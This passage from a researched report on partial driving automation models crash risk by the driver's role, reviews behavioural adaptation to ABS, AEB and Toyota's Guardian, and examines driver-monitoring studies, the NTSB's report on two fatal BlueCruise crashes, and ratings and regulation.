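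Both products contain *a*, so for the same software they differ only in whether the other factor is *h* or *s*. The hypothesis therefore means that supervisors miss a much larger share of hazards than drivers do. If the software that misses 2 percent were the backup instead, the risk would be 1% × 2%, or 0.02 percent, which is a thirtieth of the risk with the better supervisor.

Measured values of *s* range from almost zero to 100 percent. In a 1997 experiment by Stanton and colleagues, four of 12 drivers hit the car ahead when their ACC failed, according to a review by the Belgian road safety centre Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006). That makes *s* about 33 percent, but with so few drivers the true figure could be from 10 to 65 percent, a range that includes the break-even point. In the simulator study of a curve that the system couldn't handle, all 32 people ended up in the oncoming lane.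 The MIT annotators found no failures among roughly 390 prompt reactions by Tesla drivers. Since *s* evidently depends on how visible the failure is and how much time it leaves, a car has no single value of *s*.

### Relaxing the assumptions

Multiplying *h* by *a* assumes that the person and the backup miss hazards independently, but they may tend to miss the same ones. PARTS found that AEB works less well in the dark, when people also see poorly. If AEB misses half of all hazards but three quarters of those that the driver misses, the risk is 0.75 percent instead of 0.5 percent. Multiplying can also overstate the risk, because a driver who looks down at a phone on a clear day misses hazards that a camera detects easily. The supervised arrangement needs no correction, because *s* already covers only the hazards that the automation missed.

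Even if an automated backup catches nothing, the risk is no higher than in manual driving, unless the backup causes crashes itself. Suppose manual driving leads to ten crashes over five million miles, and AEB would prevent five of them. If AEB also braked for no reason once every 50,000 miles, it would do so 100 times over that distance. If one in 50 of those false stops led to a crash, they would cause two crashes, and AEB would still prevent three on balance. If one in 20 did, they would cause five crashes, as many as AEB prevented.

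False interventions matter more when the system has more authority, as the MCAS crashes showed. AEB usually warns the driver, then brakes lightly, then hard, but in a sudden emergency it can go straight to full braking. *ADAS Automatic Emergency Brake System*, from Bundeswehr University Munich, leaves open whether drivers can cope with an intervention they did not expect.

The model also holds the number of hazards constant. Continuous automation could reduce that number, for example by keeping a longer gap to the car ahead. If it prevented a fifth of hazards, the figure for the supervised car with the inattentive driver would fall from 1.2 to 0.96 percent, just below the figure for manual driving.

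The hardest assumption to defend is that *s* stays the same as the automation improves. Gill Pratt, who then headed Toyota's research institute, worried that drivers come to trust a system too much over many miles without having to take over. The rarer the takeovers, the stronger this habit could grow, Pratt argued in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017). An invented example shows what this could do to the risk:

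| Automation misses (*a*) | Supervisor misses (*s*) | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 100% | 0.2% |

The first car is safer than manual driving because its driver has to pay attention. The second is more reliable but more dangerous, which illustrates Norman's claim that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete. As the automation improves further, the risk eventually has to fall, because a supervisor cannot miss more than 100 percent of hazards. Once the automation misses fewer hazards than an alert driver, the car is safer than manual driving even if the person is asleep. The rise in risk is not inevitable, though. If *s* were 30 percent in the second car and 60 percent in the third, both would have a risk of 0.6 percent.

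### Whether a backup changes how people drive

The case for automation as the backup assumes that people drive as carefully with it as without it. If they relax, the share of hazards they miss, *h*, rises. Psychologists call such changes in behaviour behavioural adaptation. If automatic emergency braking (AEB) misses half of all hazards, a driver would have to miss twice as many as before to lose the whole benefit.

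The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from taxi drivers in Munich. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested anti-lock brakes (ABS), which release and reapply the brakes many times a second to keep the wheels from locking. This lets drivers steer during hard braking and often stop sooner on wet roads. According to the theory of risk homeostasis, people aim for a level of risk they find acceptable, and offset any safety improvement by driving less carefully. Under this theory, ABS should have no lasting effect on accidents.

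The researchers randomly assigned drivers to otherwise identical taxis with and without ABS, so careful drivers could not choose the cars with ABS. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid reports that the taxis with ABS had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Drivers with ABS went faster, took curves more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and braked very hard more often. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

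Sagberg and colleagues observed taxis on the road to Oslo airport for *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*. Taxis with ABS followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without, a difference of about 13 metres at 80 km/h. Speeds did not differ, possibly because traffic was dense. The study did not randomly assign drivers, and differences in their backgrounds could explain why those with ABS also changed lanes less and wore seat belts less often.

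Ordinary drivers did not behave like the taxi drivers. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent people instrumented cars for two months, with ABS working in only one of them. Speed, following distance, acceleration and lane changes did not differ significantly between the two months. A month may be too short for habits to change, and taxi drivers spend far more time learning what their brakes can do. Such knowledge seems to matter, because in an earlier test-track experiment with 81 Canadians, those who had seen the advantages of ABS drove faster than those who had not. But in a national survey that Mazzae and colleagues cite, many American drivers did not know what ABS did or whether their car had it, so they could hardly take more risks because of it.

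Crash records rule out the possibility that drivers offset the whole benefit of antilock brakes (ABS) by driving less safely. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, used American data from 1995 to 2007 and found that ABS reduced all crashes by 6 percent in cars and 8 percent in light trucks. Its net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. Fatal collisions with pedestrians fell, but fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9 percent, and by 34 percent on wet, snowy or icy roads. Riskier driving could explain the rise in run-off-road crashes, but Kahane and Dang had no convincing explanation for it and no evidence for any cause. The rise had been about 28 percent in the early 1990s, when many drivers did not know how to use ABS and let up on the brake pedal.

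ABS is also only partly comparable to a silent backup, because it improves braking that the driver has started, and a driver can deliberately use the extra grip to go faster in the rain. Electronic stability control, which helps when a car starts to skid, is a closer match because drivers rarely notice it. NHTSA found that cars with stability control were 23 percent less likely to be in a fatal crash, and light trucks 20 percent less likely. As with AEB, the benefit was large despite any adaptation by drivers.

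Evidence on newer systems is mixed. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, matched every speeding ticket issued in Israel in 2018 to 2.6 million cars. Models that warn drivers about leaving the lane, following too closely or hitting a pedestrian had roughly 11 to 14 percent more tickets than comparable models without these warnings. Once the team accounted for parking tickets, as a sign of general rule-breaking, the link remained only for models whose drivers were prone to violations. The data cover car models rather than individual drivers, and people who like to drive fast may buy newer or more powerful cars. The data also cannot show whether anyone sped up after getting the warnings.

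Adaptation may also spread to other drivers. In the simulator experiments of *Trusting Other Vehicles' Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving* (2020), people drove through intersections in a car without driver assistance. They protected themselves less when they believed an approaching car had AEB. Studies that compare equipped with unequipped cars would miss this effect, because drivers of both kinds of car can become less careful around equipped ones. The effect would matter much on real roads only if drivers widely knew which cars have AEB.

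*Literature Review of Behavioral Adaptations to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2016), written for the AAA Foundation, concludes that drivers' reactions depend on how accurately they understand a system. That fits the ABS studies, but it also means that it may be hard to inform drivers about a system without changing how they drive. A driver who understands AEB well knows that it often fails, and that knowledge may be the best protection against relying on it.

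### Systems that mix the roles

Some systems don't fit either arrangement as a whole, because the driver's role can differ by task. With ACC alone, the driver steers but becomes the backup for braking. Steering may keep the driver's eyes on the road, so *s* could be lower than with lane centering added, but it is still not zero. In a test-track experiment with 18 drivers that Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid describes, people using ACC responded to the brake lights of the car ahead within a safe time about a third less often than without it.

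The review also reports less favourable effects of ACC on following distance than the trials Cicchino lists. In one simulator study, drivers with ACC went faster and had smaller minimum gaps, and in a field trial they tended to follow more closely. These ACC systems were prototypes and early versions from the 1990s. Because drivers choose the gap setting, ACC can lengthen the gap for some and shorten it for others.

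Lane centering that stays on while the driver steers is harder to classify, because both can act at the same time. If the driver keeps steering, the risk is close to *h* × *a*, as when the automation is the backup. If the driver rests a hand on the wheel and lets the car steer, the risk is *a* × *s*. A driver can move from one arrangement to the other within a minute. In Kaber and Endsley's experiment, people recovered better from failures when they shared in carrying out each action. That is a reason to prefer this design to one that switches off when the driver steers, although it does not guarantee that drivers will keep steering.

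In a car with ACC, lane centering and AEB, the person backs up the continuous systems, and AEB backs up the person. If AEB catches half of what the person misses, it halves the risk both in manual driving and with the continuous systems on. The supervised car's risk falls to 0.3 percent with the better supervisor and 0.6 percent with the worse one, compared with 0.5 percent for manual driving with AEB. The break-even value of *s* is still 50 percent.

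But AEB and ACC often rely on the same camera and radar, so AEB is likely to miss an object that ACC has missed. Suppose AEB misses 90 percent of the hazards that ACC misses. The supervised car's risk is then 0.54 percent even with the better supervisor, slightly higher than for manual driving with AEB, and the break-even value of *s* drops to about 28 percent. Emergency braking therefore protects a supervisor less than it protects a driver, unless it has its own sensors.

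### Guardian and parallel autonomy

Toyota built a research programme around automation as the backup. Pratt explained the reasoning in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt Delivers Keynote at 2016 GPU Technology Conference* (2016) with the example of a parent teaching a child golf. In series autonomy, the parent tells the child where to hit the ball and the child does it. In parallel autonomy, both hold the club and their efforts combine. Pratt also described an interleaved arrangement, in which two pilots take turns at the controls, and compared it to a car that drives itself for a while and then hands control back. A driver may not be ready for that handoff, which parallel autonomy avoids because the driver never stops driving.

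Pratt's main example was a paralysed woman who controlled a robotic arm through an implant in her brain. The implant had deteriorated, and she could no longer pick up a cube and put it in a box. When software inferred what she was trying to do and nudged the arm, she succeeded every time. She could not tell when the help was on and felt that she was doing the task herself. People who don't notice a backup have little reason to rely on it, which would keep *h* low, but they may also overestimate their own skill. One patient moving a cube is also weak evidence about drivers in traffic.

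Toyota calls its version for cars Guardian, and its system for fully automated driving Chauffeur. Pratt described anti-lock brakes, stability control and AEB as early forms of Guardian. A later version borrows envelope protection from fighter jets. According to Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2019 CES* (2019), the driver feels fully in control most of the time, but the car starts to nudge the driver back near the edge of what is safe. Unlike AEB, this version can also steer around an obstacle or accelerate out of the way.

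Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues at MIT turned the idea into a mathematical problem in 2017. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019) summarizes their method as finding a path that departs as little as possible from what the driver is doing while meeting goals such as staying on the road. In simplified form, if the driver's command is *u*ₔ, the car carries out the safe command *u* that minimises (*u* − *u*ₔ)². If the driver's own command is safe, the car carries it out unchanged. If the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees and the smallest safe turn is 5, the system adds 3. A driver who stays within the safe range never notices the system, as with a train's braking curve.

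### Objections to Guardian

If Guardian can recognise every danger and steer out of it, why should it not drive? Pratt said that the perception and planning software in Guardian and Chauffeur is basically the same. In the model, software that misses 2 percent of hazards gives a risk of 2 percent when it drives alone and 0.02 percent when it backs up an alert driver. To reach 0.02 percent alone, it would have to miss a hundredth as many hazards. Even if it missed a fifth of the hazards that drivers miss, because both have trouble with the same ones, the risk with a driver would be 0.2 percent. SiliconANGLE (2016) reports that Pratt gave this kind of reason in 2016 for thinking a guardian could save lives sooner. The argument weakens as automation improves, and it never applied to people who cannot drive.

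Drivers could also come to rely on Guardian. At the 2019 show, Pratt described a slalom in which a driver using Guardian never hits a cone "no matter what input you give". That protection gives drivers a reason to go faster, much as better brakes did in Munich. When Inside Unmanned Systems asked how Toyota would prevent over-reliance, the institute replied that the human is always in control and the technology intervenes to prevent crashes. This does not answer the question, because the Munich taxi drivers were always in control too.

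If drivers miss 1 percent of hazards in manual driving, adding a backup that misses 2 percent would leave them worse off only if they began to miss more than half. The break-even point is the same for a supervisor, which makes sense because a driver who leaves every hazard to Guardian is effectively supervising. A system that is silent most of the time is therefore not enough to keep the two roles separate. The driver also has to keep driving, and Guardian makes that more likely because the car will not follow the road by itself.

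False interventions are a bigger problem for Guardian than for AEB. Toyota acknowledges that this kind of control is much more difficult in a car than in a fighter jet, because the safe limits depend on what everything around the car is about to do. A jet's limits depend mostly on the state of the jet itself, but Guardian has to predict things like whether a van will pull out. If it predicts wrongly and swerves into the next lane, it may cause a crash that the driver would have avoided.

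Cost is another obstacle. Guardian needs much of the equipment of a self-driving car, but its owner still has to drive. Pratt (2019) wrote that Toyota needed breakthroughs in performance relative to hardware cost to put such systems in more vehicles. Buyers can notice ACC and lane centering every day but may not notice a good guardian for years.

Toyota has tested Guardian in simulators and on closed courses, and has recreated a real three-car crash on a California motorway to show that the car could have escaped by accelerating. These demonstrations show that Guardian can handle situations its engineers have studied, but they don't measure *a* for unanticipated hazards, how often Guardian would intervene wrongly, or how people would drive after a year with it. MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration* describes the system as still under development, with one version that detects when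 the driver has fallen asleep and brings the car to a safe stop. The car drives alone for those few seconds, so the risk is *a* rather than *h* × *a*.

Because Guardian and Chauffeur share their software, Toyota could test the role hypothesis more directly than a comparison of AEB with lane centering would. Researchers could randomly assign drivers to use the software for several months, either as a silent backup or as a continuous system that they supervise, and then stage the same unexpected hazards for both groups on a test track. If the supervisors missed no more hazards than the drivers with the silent backup, the hypothesis would be wrong.

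## Driver monitoring and other means of keeping drivers attentive

Carmakers use several tools to keep drivers attentive while ACC and lane centering are on. In the three-number model, the aim is to lower *s*, the share of the automation's misses that the supervisor also misses.

| Tool | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steering-torque sensing | A sensor detects small turning forces on the wheel, as a sign that the driver is holding it | Autopilot in 2020 Teslas |
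| Driver-facing camera | Software estimates where the driver is looking from the head and eyes | Ford's BlueCruise |
| Escalating alerts | The car shows a message, then adds sounds, then may slow down | Most systems |
| Lockout | After a long lapse, the driver cannot use the system again for a time, often the rest of the trip | Autopilot, Super Cruise |
| Geofencing | The system works only on roads that the carmaker has mapped and approved | BlueCruise in hands-free mode |
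| Shared control | Lane centering stays on while the driver steers within the lane | BlueCruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist |

Sensors, alerts and lockouts respond to drivers who have already stopped paying attention. Shared control is meant to keep drivers attentive by having them do some of the steering.

### A month with Autopilot's reminders

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) studied 14 people new to partial automation, who each had a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot in these cars monitored drivers only through steering torque. If it detected none, it flashed a light and showed an icon on the central screen. If the driver did nothing for about 15 seconds, it added sounds, and within seconds it could slow the car and lock the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

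The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and got 3,858 alerts, or one every 3.2 miles. Only 72 alerts went beyond the silent first stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Average length of a first-stage alert | 3.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts (total) | 9 | 1 |

Drivers learned to respond before the alerts escalated, but also how much time they had to do so. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first, and the share spent looking away from both the road and the screen was 9 points higher. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended.

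Response times improved only slightly. First-stage alerts became about 0.4 seconds shorter, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.8 seconds to put a hand back in both the first week and the last. Multiplying the alert rates by their average lengths gives about 16 minutes of alerts per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 17 in week 4. The total hardly changed, but drivers had fewer long lapses and more short ones. That may well be safer, because doubling the length of a glance away from the road can more than double the risk.

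The study had no group without reminders, so it cannot show how the same drivers would have behaved without them. The team also analysed only the alerts and the ten seconds before and after each one, so the results don't show whether drivers became more distracted over whole trips.

Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them for 12, so the decline in lockouts mostly reflects what that driver learned. Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts deter persistent misuse. Three of the four drivers tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds of a lockout. Slowing the car would probably not have been enough to change their behaviour, though they may not have understood the message.

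Improved attention reminders did not visibly help in Reagan and colleagues' study of Volvo drivers. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that only the third group had the updated reminders, and its drivers were distracted from the beginning. But the researchers had recruited that group because they drove a lot on motorways, so the comparison cannot show that the update made no difference.

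### Steering sensors and cameras

Torque sensing is a poor measure of attention. In the Tesla study, drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel at the start of 52 percent of the first-stage alerts for which their hands were visible on video. They were touching the wheel without turning it enough for the sensor to detect. They stopped most alerts by nudging the wheel, occasionally with a knee, or by turning a small dial on it, none of which requires looking at the road. The alerts also drew drivers' eyes away from the road because they appeared on the central screen. Drivers looked at the road 77 percent of the time before a first-stage alert and 56 percent during one.

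A driver can also go a long time without touching the wheel. In a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB cites this case in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026), its report on two later crashes in Fords. It says Ford's system, which uses a camera as well as torque sensing, is an improvement on torque sensing alone.

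Cameras come closer to measuring attention, but comparing different brands cannot show how much they help. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a survey in which users of Super Cruise and Autopilot were more likely than users of ProPILOT Assist to do things that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. Super Cruise has a camera, and both Super Cruise and Autopilot have lockouts, which ProPILOT Assist lacks. This does not show that cameras and lockouts make drivers less attentive, because the systems also differ in marketing, reliability and who buys them. A fair test would randomly assign drivers to different kinds of monitoring in the same model of car.

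### Drivers who looked and still crashed

Even a camera that measured gaze perfectly could not show whether a driver was ready to act. The strongest evidence comes from *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, by Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), who worked mainly at Volvo. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), describes the procedure and analyses the videos.

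On a Swedish test track, 76 people supervised a Volvo while a safety driver in the back seat helped to simulate highly reliable automation. The Volvo followed another car at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes, until the car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed an inflatable car or a garbage bag about three seconds away. Drivers could have glimpsed the obstacle from a crest about eight seconds earlier. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

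The researchers had told all 76 drivers that the automation had limits and that they might have to intervene if there were objects in the lane. Sixty had also received detailed classroom training. Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, yet 21 drivers (28 percent) hit the obstacle while looking at it. A third of these drivers never put their hands on the wheel, and about half never started to steer. Nearly all of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act.

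A rule that drivers must hold the wheel did not clearly change how many drivers crashed. Nine of the 30 drivers under the rule crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it. These groups are small, so the rule could have lowered the crash rate by as much as 17 percentage points or raised it by as much as 25.

The track had no other traffic and staff sat in the back, so some drivers may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. Drivers hit the car about as often (8 of 30) as the garbage bag (13 of 46), so indifference to hitting a bag probably doesn't explain the crashes. The 28 percent crash rate may not apply to real roads, but the result shows that instructions, reminders and a clear view of the obstacle are not always enough to prevent a crash.

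All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust in the automation. This suggests that trust delayed their response, but the researchers measured trust after the test, when drivers who had just crashed had a reason to say they had relied on the car.

Drivers' earlier behaviour may have given some warning of a crash. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) used the full half hour of driving from 54 of the participants to develop an algorithm to predict who would crash. Three patterns were associated with a higher risk: looking at the road too little, staring too fixedly at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. The first was the most common, appearing in 70 percent of the drivers who crashed. A camera that monitored the whole trip might therefore identify many unready drivers whose eyes were on the road at the critical moment. Researchers would need to test the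 algorithm on other drivers and on real roads before a carmaker could rely on it.

Holding the wheel may help more when the car steers wrongly than when it fails to avoid an obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who ignored visual reminders had to put their hands on the wheel. These drivers coped better when the car drifted out of its lane. A driver can feel the car steering wrongly and correct it almost by reflex, whereas responding to an obstacle ahead requires realising that the car is not going to avoid it.

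Victor and colleagues conclude that automation should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must lead and share control.

### Shared control

In the IIHS study *Design intent gets lost in translation*, Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,260 owners, split about equally among Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford and Nissan. The Ford and Nissan systems had shared control, while the Tesla and GM systems stopped centering the car when the driver steered.

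Owners watched videos filmed from a car with partial automation on and said what they would do. In one video the road was clear. In another, the car overtook a pickup and trailer that kept to the very edge of the next lane. In the third, the pickup first swerved in and out of its lane.

On the clear road, owners of the two kinds of system were about equally likely to say that they would have no hands on the wheel. Owners with shared control were 40 percent less likely to say so when the pickup was close and 48 percent less likely when it had swerved. Few people in any group planned to have no hands on the wheel, so the absolute differences were small. In the second and third videos, about 5 percent of owners with shared control planned to, compared with 9 to 10 percent of the others. Owners with shared control were also 26 to 36 percent more likely, depending on the video, to say that they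 would steer towards one side of the lane.

The survey recorded only what owners intended to do, and it compared just two brands with two others, so a difference between the brands' customers could look like an effect of shared control. Most owners in all four groups, including Tesla's and GM's, also believed their system stayed on when they steered. Shared control could still have shaped owners' habits without their noticing, as Mueller and colleagues suggest, but the survey cannot distinguish this from a difference between customers.

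The NTSB cites separate research in which drivers stayed more engaged when lane centering yielded more easily to their hands. The car held its lane less precisely, and drivers could feel that it was imperfect. This fits Endsley's automation conundrum and suggests that designers could keep drivers engaged by deliberately making the steering feel less capable than it is. The benefit applies only to systems that require hands on the wheel.

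Most people may not want to share the steering with the system. Between 66 and 76 percent of owners in each group preferred to let the system handle it. Current systems let drivers steer but hardly require them to, and straight motorways need little steering from anyone.

### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph. The NTSB reported on both crashes in March 2026. The cars had a camera, geofencing and shared control, so the crashes show that a fairly well-equipped system can fail.

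The first crash was at night on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda with a drunk driver had stopped in the centre lane. The car ahead of the Ford swerved around it, much as in Volvo's experiment, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. The Honda's driver died. Above 65 mph, Ford's ACC was designed not to slow for vehicles its sensors had not detected moving, because at that speed it might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle. AEB did not act either, and Ford said it would not have expected it to in such conditions, so avoiding the crash depended on the driver.

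The camera recorded where the driver was looking in the last five seconds:

1. central screen, 1.4 seconds
2. road, 0.4 seconds
3. central screen, 1.6 seconds
4. road, 0.4 seconds
5. central screen, 1.0 second
6. road, 0.2 seconds

Ford's system gave an alert only after the driver had looked away for five seconds straight, and each brief glance at the road restarted the count. The driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

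The second crash was in roadworks in Philadelphia. The driver was impaired by alcohol and going about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The Ford hit one of two stopped cars and pushed it into the other, and both their drivers died. According to the camera's data, the Ford's driver had looked towards the windscreen for all of the last five seconds. But a still image showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had someone hold a phone there in another Mach-E, and the system consistently classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen.

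Shared control made no difference in either crash. The San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver appeared to be resting her forearms on it.

Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, has stricter criteria for driver monitoring, which NTSB compares with Ford's design:

| | Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Alert after one continuous look away | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
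| Alert for repeated short glances away | None | After 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | A fraction of a second could be enough | 2 seconds |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

A car that met these criteria would probably have warned the San Antonio driver again. But he had already looked up at two warnings and gone back to the screen each time, like the Tesla drivers who learned to silence an alert and resume what they were doing. Slowing the car or locking him out of the system after repeated warnings might have worked better than another audible warning.

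NTSB recommended that Ford detect short glances away from the road that add up over time, detect phones in the driver's line of sight, keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and set stricter limits on speeding. Drivers could set the speed-limit feature up to 20 mph above the limit or turn it off. ArcaMax reports that a Ford spokesperson replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This doesn't answer NTSB's criticism that the system was unsafe in some respects even when it worked as designed.

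The two crashes revealed specific weaknesses that Ford can fix, but they cannot show how often monitoring fails or how many lapses BlueCruise's alerts have ended safely.

### Ratings and regulation

IIHS tests whether a system tracks the driver's head and eyes accurately, detects a phone-sized object in the driver's hand and resists tricks such as a weight on the steering wheel. In its first safeguard ratings, in March 2024, none of the 14 systems earned the top grade and only one earned "acceptable", the second-highest of four. NTSB notes that IIHS and Consumer Reports had both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other systems, though they disagreed about some vehicles. IIHS bases its ratings on research about attention and misuse, so a high rating is not evidence of fewer crashes.

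European rules go further than American ones. Since July 2026, the European Union has required every new car to monitor the driver's gaze and warn of distraction, including in manual driving. UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems in Europe and other places that apply UN vehicle rules, requires a car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to escalate its warnings if not. If the driver still does not respond, the car must stop itself. The regulation also requires measures to prevent drivers from continuing to use the system if they repeatedly become disengaged.

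The United States has no such standard, and NTSB has asked NHTSA to require effective driver monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2. NHTSA has instead acted against individual systems. In December 2023, under pressure from the agency, Tesla recalled about two million cars and updated their software to strengthen Autopilot's alerts. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate.

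The agency is also investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still requires supervision. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* reports that by April 2026 the agency was escalating that investigation after a series of crashes. Tesla wants approval to offer the system throughout Europe, but a Swedish transport authority has recommended voting against it unless Tesla removes the system's ability to exceed speed limits, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026).

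Researchers could use the Autopilot recall to test whether stronger alerts prevent crashes, because it changed the alerts in cars that people already owned. They could compare crashes per mile driven with Autopilot on, before and after the update, on similar roads and in similar traffic. For most other brands, this comparison would first need better records. Carmakers must report certain Level 2 crashes to NHTSA, but they can only report crashes they know about, and Ford learned of one of the two BlueCruise crashes from a message board post.
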